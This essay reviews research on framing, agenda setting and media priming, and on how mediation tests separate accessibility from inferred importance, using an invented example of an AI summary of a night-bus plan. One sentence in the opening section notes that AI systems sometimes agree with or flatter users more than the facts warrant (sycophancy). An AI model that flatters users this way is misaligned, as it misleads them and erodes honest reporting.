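# How framing and emphasis in AI outputs shift users' judgements: accessibility or inferred importance

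## How can emphasis alone change a judgement?

Framing effects are changes in people's judgements caused by how a message presents a matter, not by a change in the matter itself. A newspaper can report a planning dispute mainly as a question of jobs or mainly as a question of wildlife, and readers of the two reports will often think differently about the plan. Researchers in communication, political science and psychology have studied such effects for about half a century, using news stories, campaign messages and survey questions. AI systems now produce text that can influence judgements in the same way. They summarise documents, suggest a writer's next sentence, answer questions, and sometimes agree with or flatter the user more than the facts warrant, which researchers call sycophancy.

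Few researchers doubt that emphasis can change opinion, although Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in a review of linguistic framing, stress that its effects are not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves. Researchers disagree about the mechanism. When a report emphasises some considerations (facts, values or aspects that a person may weigh when forming a judgement), those considerations may come to mind more readily afterwards, which psychologists call greater accessibility. Readers may instead infer from the emphasis that these points matter, which is inferred importance. Or they may learn something new from the report, or change what they hold true or good about a point they already knew, in which case the emphasis itself explains little of the change in judgement.

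### Agenda setting, priming and framing

Agenda setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues people call important. The best-known statement of the idea is from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote in 1963 that the press is much better at telling readers what to think about than what to think. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested it during the 1968 American presidential campaign by comparing the issues that 100 undecided voters thought important with the amount of coverage each issue received on television and in newspapers and magazines (Scheufele, 2000, *Agenda-Setting, Priming, and Framing Revisited*). The two matched closely. This correlation could not show whether voters' priorities followed the coverage or the coverage followed voters' priorities, but Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder later varied the news coverage in a series of experiments and found that coverage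 alone shifted people's priorities.

Media priming occurs when coverage of an issue changes how heavily people weigh that issue in evaluating a politician or a policy. Lee and McLeod (2020), in *Reconceptualizing Cognitive Media Effects Theory and Research Under the Judged Usability Model*, cite the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s as a classic case. After the scandal broke, Americans' views on foreign policy had more influence on how they rated President Reagan's performance.

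Framing is the way a message presents an issue. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, Druckman (2001) separates two kinds of framing that researchers had often conflated. One of them, emphasis framing, stresses some considerations over others, so the versions of a message differ in content. In one survey experiment he reviews, people tended to support government spending on the poor when the question presented it as a chance for poor people to get ahead, and tended to oppose it when the question presented it as a cause of higher taxes.

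Equivalence framing puts logically identical information into different words. In the standard example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), students imagined a disease that was about to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes against it, each of which would leave 200 survivors on average. One group of 152 students read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, while the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22 per cent chose the certain option.

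Druckman notes that the disease problem yields one of the strongest framing effects on record, but the size of the effect in his own replication depended on context. With neutral labels, 68 per cent of his respondents chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 24 per cent chose it when they were described as lives lost, a gap of 44 points. The gap shrank to 15 points when he labelled the certain option as the programme of the respondent's own party and the gamble as the other party's, and to 11 points when he reversed the labels.

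When two frames carry identical information, a difference in choice cannot come from one group having learned more than the other. Emphasis framing lacks that control, so its effects are harder to interpret, but it is more realistic. Journalists rarely have two logically equivalent stories to choose between. They select facts, quote some people and not others, and lead with one aspect. A summary of a long document involves the same sort of selection, so emphasis framing is the closer model for most AI text.

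Scholars disagree about whether agenda setting, media priming and framing are separate phenomena. Scheufele groups agenda setting with media priming and explains both by accessibility. He treats framing separately, explaining it by the way people interpret events and assign responsibility for them. Lee and McLeod think this division is mistaken. In their view, a news story that stresses an issue sets off much the same process in the reader whatever the researcher calls it, and the label mostly depends on what the researcher asks about afterwards: the country's biggest problem (agenda setting), the president's performance (media priming) or the reader's opinion of a policy (framing).

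### The weighted-sum model

Behind much of this work lies a simple piece of arithmetic. It treats an attitude as a sum over considerations, in which the person multiplies how good or bad the object looks on each consideration by the weight that the consideration carries:

attitude = (weight₁ × evaluation₁) + (weight₂ × evaluation₂) + …

The formula comes from Martin Fishbein's 1963 expectancy-value model, and Lee and McLeod build their own theory on it by splitting the weight into importance and relevance. The weights add up to 1, so one consideration can gain weight only if another loses it. This fits the Reagan case, in which foreign policy gained influence on his ratings as people's views on aid to Black Americans lost much of theirs.

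In an invented example, a resident judges a plan for a night-bus service. She rates it −2 on safety, because she dislikes the thought of waiting at a dark stop, and +3 on convenience. If she weights the two equally, her judgement is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 3 = +0.5, mildly in favour. She then reads an AI summary that leads with safety, and her judgement falls to −0.5.

Perhaps safety is now more likely to come to mind. Suppose that when someone asks her about the bus, she bases her answer only on the first consideration she thinks of. Reading the summary raised the chance that this is safety from 50 to 70 per cent. She thinks no worse of the plan's safety than before and has not decided that safety matters more.

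She may instead have drawn a conclusion from the order of the summary. The writer, human or AI, put safety first, so she infers that safety is probably the main issue and decides that it deserves a weight of 0.7.

Both weights may also have stayed at 0.5 while the summary changed what she believed about the route. It mentioned that half the stops have no working lights. She had expected better lighting, so her evaluation of safety dropped from −2 to −4.

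Or the passage on safety brought up the late crowds that will gather at the stop under her bedroom window, which she had never considered. Noise now enters the sum at −2.5, and safety, convenience and noise each have a third of the weight.

| Route | What changes | Calculation | Average judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Safety comes to mind in 70% of answers, up from 50% | 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 3 | −0.5 |
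| Inferred importance | Safety gets a weight of 0.7, up from 0.5 | 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 3 | −0.5 |
| Belief change | The evaluation of safety falls from −2 to −4 | 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 3 | −0.5 |
| Learning | A new consideration enters at −2.5 | (−2 + 3 − 2.5) ÷ 3 | −0.5 |

We therefore cannot tell the route from the final answer. On the accessibility route, though, any single answer would be either −2 or +3, and −0.5 is the average over many askings, or over many residents like her. In principle, we could detect accessibility from the scatter of the answers. In practice, the scatter is a poor guide, because a survey usually asks each person once, people differ in their evaluations to begin with, and most of them probably think of more than one thing before they answer.

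Further questions can help distinguish some of the routes. If the researcher also asks how safe the service would be, she will see a fall from −2 to −4, and if she asks people to list their thoughts, they may mention the noise. Accessibility and inferred importance are much harder to tell apart, because researchers usually estimate a weight from how strongly people's evaluation of one consideration predicts their overall judgement, and by that measure safety would have a weight of 0.7 on both routes. Researchers are therefore interested in mediation tests, which try to measure the step between message and judgement, for instance by timing how quickly people respond to words about safety.

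The model separates what a person thinks of each consideration from how much that consideration counts, but it doesn't explain why it counts that much. Nor does it assume that people do these sums in their heads. Lee and McLeod suggest that a buyer comparing cars may come fairly close, listing features and deciding how much each one matters. Most everyday judgements involve fewer considerations and much less effort.

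### From stored knowledge to judgement

Explaining this requires a model of the stages involved, and Lee and McLeod set one out, drawing largely on the work of the psychologist E. Tory Higgins. It begins with availability, which in this literature means only that the knowledge is in memory. Noise under the window was not available to the resident until she read about it, so no reminder could have brought it to mind before then.

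Accessibility is how readily something already in memory comes to mind. It depends on how often and how recently the person has used the knowledge (Menon and Raghubir, 2003). It can be chronic, as when almost any story about gun laws makes a campaigner against handguns think of public safety, or temporary, as when a nature documentary leaves a viewer thinking about the environment just as the talk turns to a building project. Accessibility is distinct from the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1973. People using that heuristic judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, or by how easily they estimate examples would.

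What comes to mind also depends on applicability, which is how well the parts of a message that the reader notices fit the knowledge she has stored. A sentence about broken street lights fits what the resident knows about safety but has little to do with what she knows about timetables. Accessibility and applicability together determine activation, the step at which stored knowledge enters working memory.

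Accessibility and fit can trade off. Higgins and Brendl (1995), in *Accessibility and Applicability*, had people read about a person whose behaviour fitted the idea "conceited" to varying degrees. The idea was habitually more accessible to some readers than to others, and the experimenters primed it beforehand for some of them. Lee and McLeod take two rules from this research. High accessibility can make up for a poor fit, so someone who habitually looks for conceit will find it in a vague description. But if a rival idea such as "self-confident" fits the description well, and better than "conceited" does, readers don't apply the accessible idea.

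A message can influence this step without changing the basic facts. In an experiment that Lee and McLeod review, students read one of several news stories about a planned cut in state funding for universities. The stories shared the same core facts but highlighted different aspects of the plan, such as the conflict over it or its consequences. The thoughts that students listed afterwards leaned towards whatever their version had highlighted. The experiment shows what came to mind, but not whether the students would have relied on those thoughts in judging the plan.

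This check is separate from activation because people can discard a thought that has come to mind. Higgins calls it judged usability, meaning that the person assesses whether the activated consideration is important and relevant enough to use for the judgement at hand. In a study by Patricia Devine, white Americans with low and high levels of prejudice knew the same derogatory stereotypes of Black people, yet after priming with those stereotypes, the low-prejudice participants were less likely to express such beliefs. They had set the activated thoughts aside. Inferred importance acts at this stage, since a reader who takes prominence as a sign that safety matters is more likely to use safety in her judgement and give it a large weight. Belief change also acts between activation and judgement, by altering her evaluation of the plan's safety.

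Applicability and judged usability are easy to confuse because both are about fit, and some authors have used "applicability" for both. Applicability concerns the match between message and memory before a thought is active, whereas judged usability concerns the match between an active thought and the question the person has to answer. "Salience" is also ambiguous. Some writers use it to mean that an issue is easy to recall and others to mean that it is noteworthy, and a test of mechanism has to separate the two.

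The check takes effort, and Lee and McLeod accept that people without the motivation or ability to make it may fall back on whatever is accessible. The same summary could therefore influence a hurried reader through accessibility and a careful reader through inferred importance. *Accessibility revisited*, a review chapter by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, makes the related point, from within accessibility research, that knowing how accessible a piece of information is isn't enough to predict how it will influence a judgement.

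### Why the route matters in practice

Suppose the city wants residents to judge the bus plan on its merits and worries about the effect of the summary. What it should do depends on whether the summary made some considerations come to mind more easily or led readers to infer that those considerations were important. Trust in the source, warnings, delay and balancing information are expected to have different effects in the two cases, although experiments have tested some of these expectations more thoroughly than others.

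If emphasis works by passive accessibility, trust in the source should hardly matter, because a mention of dark bus stops brings safety to mind whoever makes it. Inferred importance depends on trust almost by definition, because a reader learns something from prominence only if she thinks the source had good reason to choose it. Druckman tested this with a news article about a Ku Klux Klan request to hold a rally. The article stressed either free speech or public safety and was attributed to either the *New York Times* or the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid. On a seven-point scale of tolerance for the rally, *Times* readers averaged 4.22 after the free-speech version and 2.56 after the public-safety version. *Enquirer* readers averaged 3.29 and 3.35, so the emphasis made almost no difference to them.

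That result is evidence against a purely passive process, but the evidence is limited. Each version had only 17 or 18 readers, and the statistical evidence that the source made a difference was borderline. People may also read a tabloid less attentively, which would weaken any effect of accessibility too. And trust should matter just as much for belief change and learning, because a reader who distrusts a source has little reason to accept its facts. Druckman has some further evidence on this last point, since the frames also changed how important readers thought considerations such as free speech were, but only among readers of the *Times*.

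A warning should help most against inferred importance. If the summary carried a note that the order of its points was arbitrary, a reader would no longer have reason to treat the order as a signal. The note would not change what she had learned about the broken lights or the noise, so it would be more useful to check whether those claims are true. A warning might even strengthen the effect of accessibility, because pointing out the text's emphasis on safety mentions safety again. It could reduce that effect only if the reader deliberately corrected for the imbalance.

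Accessibility from a single recent reading should fade, along with its effect on judgement, unless further reading renews it. A changed belief, or a conclusion that safety is the main issue, can outlast any memory of the summary. Testing judgements after a delay can therefore help separate these explanations, but a lasting effect doesn't rule out accessibility. Scheufele describes a rival account of how people form attitudes, in which they update a running tally as they read and then forget the reasons. On that account, a resident who lowered her tally while safety was briefly on her mind would still be at −0.5 a month later, which could be mistaken for a change in importance or belief.

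The information needed to balance a judgement depends on how emphasis changed it. If emphasis only made safety more accessible in the resident's mind, a reminder that the bus is also convenient should be enough to restore the balance. If she has inferred that safety matters more, she needs some sign that convenience matters as much, such as equal prominence or an argument. If she now believes that the stops are dark, praise for the timetable may offset her low opinion of safety in her overall judgement, but only better information about the lighting can change that opinion.

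Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault used a national survey about a rally by an extremist group to test what happens when people hear both sides. Respondents who heard only about free speech tended to allow the rally, and those who heard only about the risk of violence tended to oppose it. Among people who heard both arguments, the framing effect disappeared, and they relied on their general principles about freedom and order. Accessibility and inferred importance both predict that result, so it does little to decide between them. Druckman doubts that the result applies well outside the experiment, which gave the two arguments equal room, because people often hear much more of one than of the other.

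## Why was accessibility the first explanation?

By the 1970s, many American researchers had given up looking for persuasion by the mass media. Studies of wartime propaganda and election campaigns had found that messages mostly reinforced the views people already held. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982) gives this history as background to its research. Accessibility offered another explanation of how news could influence a viewer's judgement. Without persuading her of anything, a broadcast could change which of her existing thoughts came to mind when someone asked her opinion.

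### The altered newscasts

Iyengar and his co-authors recruited residents of New Haven, Connecticut, through classified advertisements and paid them $20 each. Most had blue-collar or clerical backgrounds, and about 30 per cent were out of work. The first experiment, with 28 people, took place in November 1980, just after Jimmy Carter lost the presidential election. The second, with 44, followed in February 1981. Participants came to a Yale office on six consecutive days. On the first day they filled in a questionnaire about politics, and on the next four they watched what they believed was the previous evening's network news. They answered the key questions again 24 hours after the last broadcast.

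The experimenters recorded the ABC or NBC news each evening, inserted real stories from an archive into the middle of the programme, and usually cut another story to make room. In the first experiment, 13 viewers saw about 18 minutes of coverage of weaknesses in American defence over four days, while 15 saw no defence stories. In the second, each of three groups of 14 or 15 viewers saw a run of stories about one topic (defence, pollution or inflation) and none about the other two. Viewers thought the study was about how the public evaluates news programmes, and none voiced suspicion afterwards.

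Viewers rated the importance of national problems by answering four questions, including how much they cared about each problem and how often they discussed it with friends. In the first experiment, defence rose from sixth to second place among eight problems for people who had seen the defence stories, and its rank did not change for the others. In the second, defence rose from sixth to fourth among viewers of the defence stories, and pollution rose from fifth to second among viewers of the pollution stories. The inflation stories had no such effect, probably because viewers already gave inflation an average of 18.5 out of 20. Outside the laboratory, Scheufele describes a study by Roy Behr and Iyengar in which television coverage influenced public concern about two of three issues, while public concern had little influence on coverage.

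The experimenters then estimated how heavily each problem counted in viewers' judgements of Carter. They correlated viewers' ratings of his handling of the problem with their ratings of his overall performance, holding party identification constant. A higher correlation suggests that the problem carried more weight.

| Problem | Correlation when the news stressed it | Correlation when the news neglected it |
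|---|---|---|
| Defence, first experiment | .59 | .38 |
| Defence, second experiment | .88 | .53 |
| Pollution, second experiment | .63 | .42 |
| Inflation, second experiment | .63 | .39 |

All four differences point the same way, but the groups were very small. With only 28 people, a gap like the one in the first experiment could easily arise by chance, and only the defence gap in the second experiment is clearly too large to arise easily that way. Ratings of Carter's competence were less consistent. In the first experiment, they correlated at .58 with ratings of his defence record among viewers who had seen no defence stories, but at only .03 among those who had.

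Iyengar and his colleagues investigated how broadcasts changed viewers' judgements, starting with whether learning explained the change. Viewers who remembered more of the stories did not come to rate the problem as more important, and the correlations were slightly negative, so they ruled out recall of information as the cause of agenda setting. In the second experiment, they also asked viewers to list their reactions to each story they remembered. The more a viewer argued with the stories, the less the problem rose in importance, with a correlation of −.40, and politically knowledgeable viewers argued most.

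They proposed accessibility as the explanation for the change in how viewers judged Carter. They suggested that after days of stories about weak defences, the subject came to mind automatically when viewers rated him, and so had more influence on the rating. They did not measure how readily it came to mind. The recall results do not settle the matter either, because a viewer can forget every story and still think of defence as soon as someone mentions Carter.

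The effect of counterarguments is harder to explain by a purely passive process. A viewer who objected that a story about Soviet weapons was one-sided had presumably thought harder about defence than a viewer who did not object. Defence should have been at least as accessible to her, yet its importance to her rose less. Iyengar and colleagues allowed for this by suggesting that agenda setting works automatically on people who know little about politics, while those who know more deliberate about the news.

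### Activation and sampling

The explanation drew on a model of memory that the psychologists Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus published in 1975. In their model, concepts form a network, and activation spreads from one concept to those linked to it. A story about ageing tanks activates the idea of defence, and then perhaps the idea of Carter's record on defence. Collins and Loftus described the traces this process leaves as activation tags. According to Scheufele, later researchers replaced this metaphor with accessibility.

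If activation weakens as it spreads, coverage of a problem should most influence judgements closely linked to it. Iyengar and his colleagues therefore expected the largest effect on ratings of Carter's overall performance, a smaller one on his competence and the smallest on his integrity. Their figures from the second experiment support only part of this prediction, although they thought the results broadly supported it. Averaged over the three problems, stressing a problem raised its correlation with overall performance by .27, with competence by .15 and with integrity by .16.

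The model fits news coverage well because coverage is both recent and repeated. The effect of a single mention of defence might wear off within hours, but several days of stories could keep the subject accessible for longer. That would explain why the experimenters still found an effect a day after the last broadcast. Years of repetition could make a concern chronically accessible. *Accessibility, priming, and political judgment* (Ottati, Wilson and Lambert, 2016) finds the idea of chronic accessibility implicit in older theories of political judgement too, and adds many temporary influences. Seeing the American flag can prime a political attitude, and calling a campaign a horse race can make people think about which candidate is likely to win. The setting in which someone answers a survey can also prime their judgements.

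In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller built a general theory of survey answers on similar foundations. He argued that on most policies, most people have a store of considerations, some of which conflict, rather than a finished opinion. When an interviewer asks a question, they average over the considerations that happen to come to mind. This would explain why many people give different answers to the same question a few months apart without having changed their minds. It also suggests how news coverage can affect answers, since people are more likely to think of considerations that have been in the news lately.

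The resident judging the night bus, for example, rated the plan −2 on safety and +3 on convenience, and an AI summary raised the chance that she would think of safety from 50 to 70 per cent. Suppose she averages four thoughts instead of relying on one, each with the same 70 per cent chance of being about safety, so that the same thought can come up more than once. Her answers vary less, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points instead of 2.3, but the summary still lowers her expected answer from +0.5 to −0.5, just as it did when she relied on one thought. Ease of recall would stop mattering only if she deliberately went through every consideration once.

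Sampling was only part of Zaller's theory. In it, people must notice a message and accept it before it can add anything to their store of considerations, and those earlier steps allow for learning and belief change.

Accessibility, combined with the availability heuristic, could also explain agenda setting. Heavy coverage makes an issue easier to retrieve from memory, according to the handbook chapter *Media Priming and Accessibility*. Someone asked to name the country's most important problem can then judge importance by how easily an issue comes to mind. Much of accessibility's appeal was that one mechanism seemed to explain the news experiments, the instability of survey answers and a good deal of laboratory psychology, without requiring that anyone trust the news or learn from it.

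### Why framing got a different explanation

Many communication researchers came to know this account in the form Vincent Price and David Tewksbury gave it in 1997. They classed agenda setting and media priming as accessibility effects and framing as an applicability effect. In *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) explain that an accessibility effect depends on the audience having spent time and attention on an issue, whatever the story says about it, while an applicability effect depends on the audience accepting a connection the story suggests between two ideas. For example, a report might present unemployment as the best basis for deciding whether taxes should rise or fall.

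Price and Tewksbury accepted that accessibility and applicability both influence whether a thought becomes active, but their "applicability effect" covers more than the match between message and memory that Higgins meant. For example, someone who accepts that unemployment is a good reason for or against a tax has judged that it is relevant, or acquired a new belief.

Scheufele and Tewksbury write that media priming occurs when news suggests to people that they ought to use certain issues as benchmarks for judging their leaders. A viewer who follows such a suggestion has inferred something about the importance of those issues, so even the definition of media priming is not purely about accessibility. Lee and McLeod go further and judge accessibility an inadequate explanation of agenda setting and media priming.

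The division is still useful because it produces testable predictions. If media priming works through accessibility alone, a source's reasons should matter as little as its reputation. Ten minutes of footage about the navy should increase the weight viewers give to defence about as much as ten minutes of argument that defence is the nation's gravest problem, if they watch both equally closely. Scheufele and Tewksbury suggest that exposure may be enough for agenda setting, while framing is more likely to require attention.

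The effect should also fade faster when other issues in the news compete for the audience's attention. Viewers don't have to be aware that the coverage influenced them, or remember seeing it. Viewers can infer importance quickly too, but they must at least notice that the source gave the issue prominence.

### Racial cues in campaign advertisements

Researchers usually measure accessibility by response latency, reasoning that people react faster to words or questions about something already on their minds. The best-known latency evidence for accessibility comes from Valentino, Hutchings and White (2002), in *Cues that Matter*. They showed people political advertisements with subtle racial cues in the images, then examined how strongly racial attitudes predicted which candidate people preferred. Many different cues strengthened that link. The latency data indicated that the cues had made racial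 attitudes more accessible, and that this explained at least part of the cues' effect on candidate preference.

Images that ran against racial stereotypes, especially those that showed Black people in a good light, weakened the effect. If bringing race to mind were enough to produce the effect, favourable images should have produced it too. A defender of accessibility can reply that the stereotypical advertisements activated a narrower idea than race, such as a resentful belief about who benefits from public money. That is plausible, but it means the effect depended on what the advertisements implied about Black people as well as on whether Black people appeared in them.

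Racial cues may also fit the accessibility explanation unusually well. Few viewers would conclude from a picture in an advertisement that race is an important reason to choose a president, and many would reject the thought if they noticed it, so inferred importance has little chance to affect their judgement. By contrast, viewers can reasonably take a week of news about defence as a sign that defence matters. When Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick measured accessibility and importance together for ordinary news issues, their results supported importance more than accessibility.

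The theory of racial priming originally held that subtle cues work better than openly hostile ones, because people who notice an appeal to prejudice reject it. Valentino later reported that attempts to replicate this difference had failed. He and his co-authors argue that the norms of American political rhetoric have changed, so open hostility no longer provokes the same rejection, and they found support for this in four nationally representative survey experiments. The failed replications weaken the case that racial cues must escape notice to work, but they don't show that the cues have no effect.

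### Which priming effects replicate

Accessibility research also drew support from laboratory studies of priming, some of which have held up much better than others. The most secure finding is that people recognise "butter" as a word more quickly after seeing "bread". David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt showed this in 1971, and laboratories have reproduced effects of this kind many times. This is good evidence that activating one concept makes related ones more accessible, but not that the added accessibility changes opinions.

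Behavioural priming is the much bolder idea that a few words can change what people do without their noticing. In 1996, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences containing words associated with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch and found no slowing. In a follow-up, the primed students walked more slowly only when the experimenters expected them to.

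Reviews of the whole literature conflict. A meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* by Wenhao Dai and colleagues (2023) combined 351 studies and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations on behaviour, which remained after several corrections for unpublished results. Erik Mac Giolla and colleagues collected 70 close replications of social priming experiments. Of the 52 that independent teams had run, none produced a significant effect in the original direction, and the average effect was practically zero. The independent replications deserve more weight because they test the original claims with new data, while corrections for unpublished results depend on assumptions about what is missing.

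These failures do not refute the accessibility account of news effects, which doesn't require a few words to change how people walk. The link between message and judgement was far more direct in New Haven, where viewers watched about 15 minutes or more of news on one problem and then answered questions about it and about the president responsible for it. A replication of work by Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer is more relevant. In 1979, they reported that people who unscrambled sentences about hostile acts then judged an ambiguous character as more hostile. When more than twenty laboratories repeated one of their experiments in 2018, the effect on that judgement was close to zero.

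Political communication researchers had relied on studies like this one to argue that an idea brought to mind incidentally could shift a judgement. Without that support, the claim needs direct evidence from politics, such as experiments that bring an issue to mind with a word puzzle instead of a news story.

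## How does a mediation test work, and what does it assume?

The New Haven experimenters explained their results by accessibility without measuring it. A mediation test measures a variable that might explain the effect, called a mediator (here, accessibility), and estimates how much of the change in judgement occurred through it. According to *Retrospective and Prospective Performance Assessments during the 2004 Election Campaign* (Malhotra and Krosnick, 2007), nobody formally tested the whole chain from news coverage through accessibility to the weight people give an issue until 2000.

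Showing each link separately does not establish mediation. For example, coverage might make an issue more accessible only to people who rarely follow politics, while accessibility might change judgements only among people who follow politics closely. Malhotra and Krosnick point out that both links would then appear in the overall figures, even though coverage had changed nobody's judgements by making the issue more accessible.

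### Multiplying along the path

Suppose 400 residents read an AI summary of the night-bus plan. A coin toss assigns each resident one of two versions, which contain the same points but lead with either safety or convenience. Residents then press a key as quickly as they can when words about safety appear on a screen, rate how important safety is on a seven-point scale, and judge the plan. The average judgement is −0.5 among those who read about safety first and +0.5 among those who read about convenience first, so the total effect of leading with safety rather than convenience is −1.0.

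The researcher fits three regressions, in which "version" is 1 for the safety-first summary and 0 for the other:

importance = constant + a₁ × version

accessibility = constant + a₂ × version

judgement = constant + direct effect × version + b₁ × importance + b₂ × accessibility

Each a is the effect of the summary on a mediator. Each b is the difference in judgement that goes with one more unit of that mediator, among people who read the same version and score the same on the other mediator. The indirect effect through a mediator is a × b. In this example, one unit of accessibility is a response 100 milliseconds faster, and the safety-first summary makes responses 50 milliseconds faster.

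| Path | Summary to mediator (a) | Mediator to judgement (b) | Effect on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 1.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Accessibility | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Direct | | | −0.3 |
| Total | | | −1.0 |

On these figures, importance accounts for 60 per cent of the effect and accessibility for 10 per cent. The remaining 30 per cent is called "direct", which means only that it did not pass through either measured variable. It could include belief change, if people read the opening of a summary more carefully and came to believe the stops were darker.

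Reuben Baron and David Kenny made this method popular in psychology in 1986. They asked researchers to show that the message changes the judgement, that it changes the mediator, and that the message's effect on the judgement weakens once the regression includes the mediator. The first requirement can be too strict, because a message can affect the judgement in two ways that cancel out. A summary that leads with safety but describes excellent new lighting might make safety seem more important and the plan seem safer, leaving the average judgement unchanged.

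Researchers often use a test that Michael Sobel published in 1982 to check whether an indirect effect could have arisen by chance. If sₐ and s_b are the standard errors of a and b, the standard error of their product is roughly √(b²sₐ² + a²s_b²). If sₐ is 0.15 and s_b is 0.08 for both mediators, the accessibility path is −0.1 with a standard error of 0.05, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The importance path is five times its standard error. Many researchers now prefer to resample their data many times and recalculate the product each time, because the product of two estimates does not follow the bell curve that Sobel's test assumes, especially in small samples.

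Including mediators in a regression can also mislead researchers who aren't testing for mediation. Malhotra and Krosnick found that half of a random sample of 40 articles on voting put a possible mediator and its presumed cause into the same regression. Researchers using such regressions regularly concluded that the cause had no effect, when it might have worked through the mediator.

### The hidden second experiment

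Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, define the quantity that a × b is meant to estimate by comparing two judgements by the same person. Say that a resident would rate the importance of safety at 5 after the safety-first summary and at 4 after the other. For her, the effect through importance is the judgement she gives after the safety-first summary, minus the judgement she would have given after that same summary if her importance rating had stayed at 4. In symbols, where 1 stands for the safety-first summary and M for the importance rating that each version produces:

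effect through importance = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

The average of this difference over everyone is the average causal mediation effect. We can observe the first term for anyone who reads the safety-first summary, but never the second, because nobody can read one summary and have the rating that the other would have produced. Randomly assigning the summaries does not solve this problem. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) works out the range of indirect effects that fit the results of such an experiment when the mediator and outcome each take only two values. The range always includes zero, so without a further assumption the researcher cannot tell whether the mediator pushed judgements up or down.

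Mediation tests usually also assume sequential ignorability, which has two parts. The first is that the version people read is unrelated to what they are like, which the coin toss guarantees. The second is that, among people who read the same version and share the same measured background, importance ratings are unrelated to anything else that influences judgement, as if a second coin toss had set them. But residents chose their own ratings, and whatever led them to a high or low rating may also have influenced what they thought of the bus.

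Trust in the AI assistant could do this, because both inferred importance and belief change depend on it. After the safety-first summary, residents who trust the assistant rate safety higher, and they also oppose the plan more because they believe what it reports about dark stops. Suppose that each additional point of importance goes with half a point more trust, and that each point of trust lowers the judgement by 0.8 through beliefs about the stops. Trust then adds 0.5 × −0.8 = −0.4 to the apparent effect of importance, whose true b is only −0.2. (Among readers of the convenience-first summary the same bias arises in reverse, because those who trust the assistant rate safety lower and like the plan more.)

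| Path | Estimate that ignores trust | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 1.0 × −0.6 = −0.6 | 1.0 × −0.2 = −0.2 |
| Accessibility | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Direct | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Total | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The total effect is correct in both columns because a coin toss decided which output each user saw. But the researcher who ignores trust will report that inferred importance explains most of the effect, when most of it came from a change in people's beliefs.

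The researcher could correct for this by asking residents, before they read anything, how much they trust the assistant. Asking them afterwards would not be safe, because the summary may have altered their trust. Imai and colleagues show that sequential ignorability allows adjustment only for characteristics that people had before the message. If the message changes something that influences both the mediator and the judgement, controlling for it does not solve the problem.

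This is a problem for testing accessibility against inferred importance, because each may influence the other. A resident who easily thinks of dark stops may conclude from that ease that safety is important, as the accessibility account of agenda setting proposes. Suppose each unit of accessibility raises importance ratings by 0.4. Then 0.2 of the one-point rise in importance began with accessibility. If we take the original b of −0.6 at face value, −0.22 of the change in judgement began with accessibility, more than twice the −0.1 in the table. The influence could equally run the other way, with people thinking more about what they have decided is important. The three regressions alone cannot show which happened.

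In *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010), John Bullock, Donald Green and Shang Ha warn that mediation analyses are likely to be biased when they use non-experimental data. The link from mediator to judgement is non-experimental even in a study that randomises the message. They welcome experiments that manipulate the mediator, but they think psychologists have paid too little attention to some threats that remain in those experiments.

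### How large would the hidden influence have to be?

A researcher cannot test sequential ignorability with the experiment's data, but she can calculate how badly it would have to fail to change the conclusion. Imai and colleagues describe a method that uses the errors from two regressions, which are the parts of each person's importance rating and judgement that the regressions leave unexplained. The correlation between these errors, ρ, is zero if no hidden influence affects both the rating and the judgement. The researcher recalculates the indirect effect for other values of ρ and finds the value at which the effect is zero.

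In the bus example, suppose importance ratings vary around their group averages with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the unexplained part of the judgement has a standard deviation of 2 points. Trust then produces a ρ of −0.24. Confounding would account for the whole importance path only if ρ were about −0.35. The researcher has to decide whether a hidden influence that strong is plausible, and she might check how closely trust is related to both answers in other surveys.

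Imai and colleagues applied the method to an experiment that Ted Brader, Nicholas Valentino and Elizabeth Suhay published in 2008. Participants read a news story that emphasised either the costs or the benefits of immigration and pictured either a white immigrant from Russia or a Hispanic immigrant from Mexico. Generally, only the story that combined costs with the Hispanic immigrant made readers more anxious and less supportive of immigration. In the reanalysis, that story raised the probability that a reader wanted less immigration by 19.5 percentage points, and 10.5 of those points (54 per cent) came through anxiety.

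In the original study, multiplying the coefficients gave 0.347, which would be larger than the total effect if it were a change in probability. The study measured opinions in categories and used a regression designed for such data, where a × b no longer gives the indirect effect. Imai and his co-authors instead predicted each reader's anxiety under both kinds of story. They then predicted her opinion twice, holding the story constant and changing only her anxiety from one predicted level to the other.

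The anxiety path stops being statistically significant when the correlation (ρ) exceeds 0.34, and it falls to zero at 0.43. A fearful temperament might produce such a correlation by making some readers both more anxious after the story and already more opposed to immigration. No agreed value marks a result as safe, so Imai and colleagues suggest comparing studies. In the best-known framing experiment of this kind, by Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley, the path falls to zero at 0.48, so that result is slightly more robust.

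The method accounts for unmeasured influences that were present before anyone read the message, but not for a second mediator that affects the first. We can therefore learn little from a reassuring ρ about whether accessibility affects importance or the reverse.

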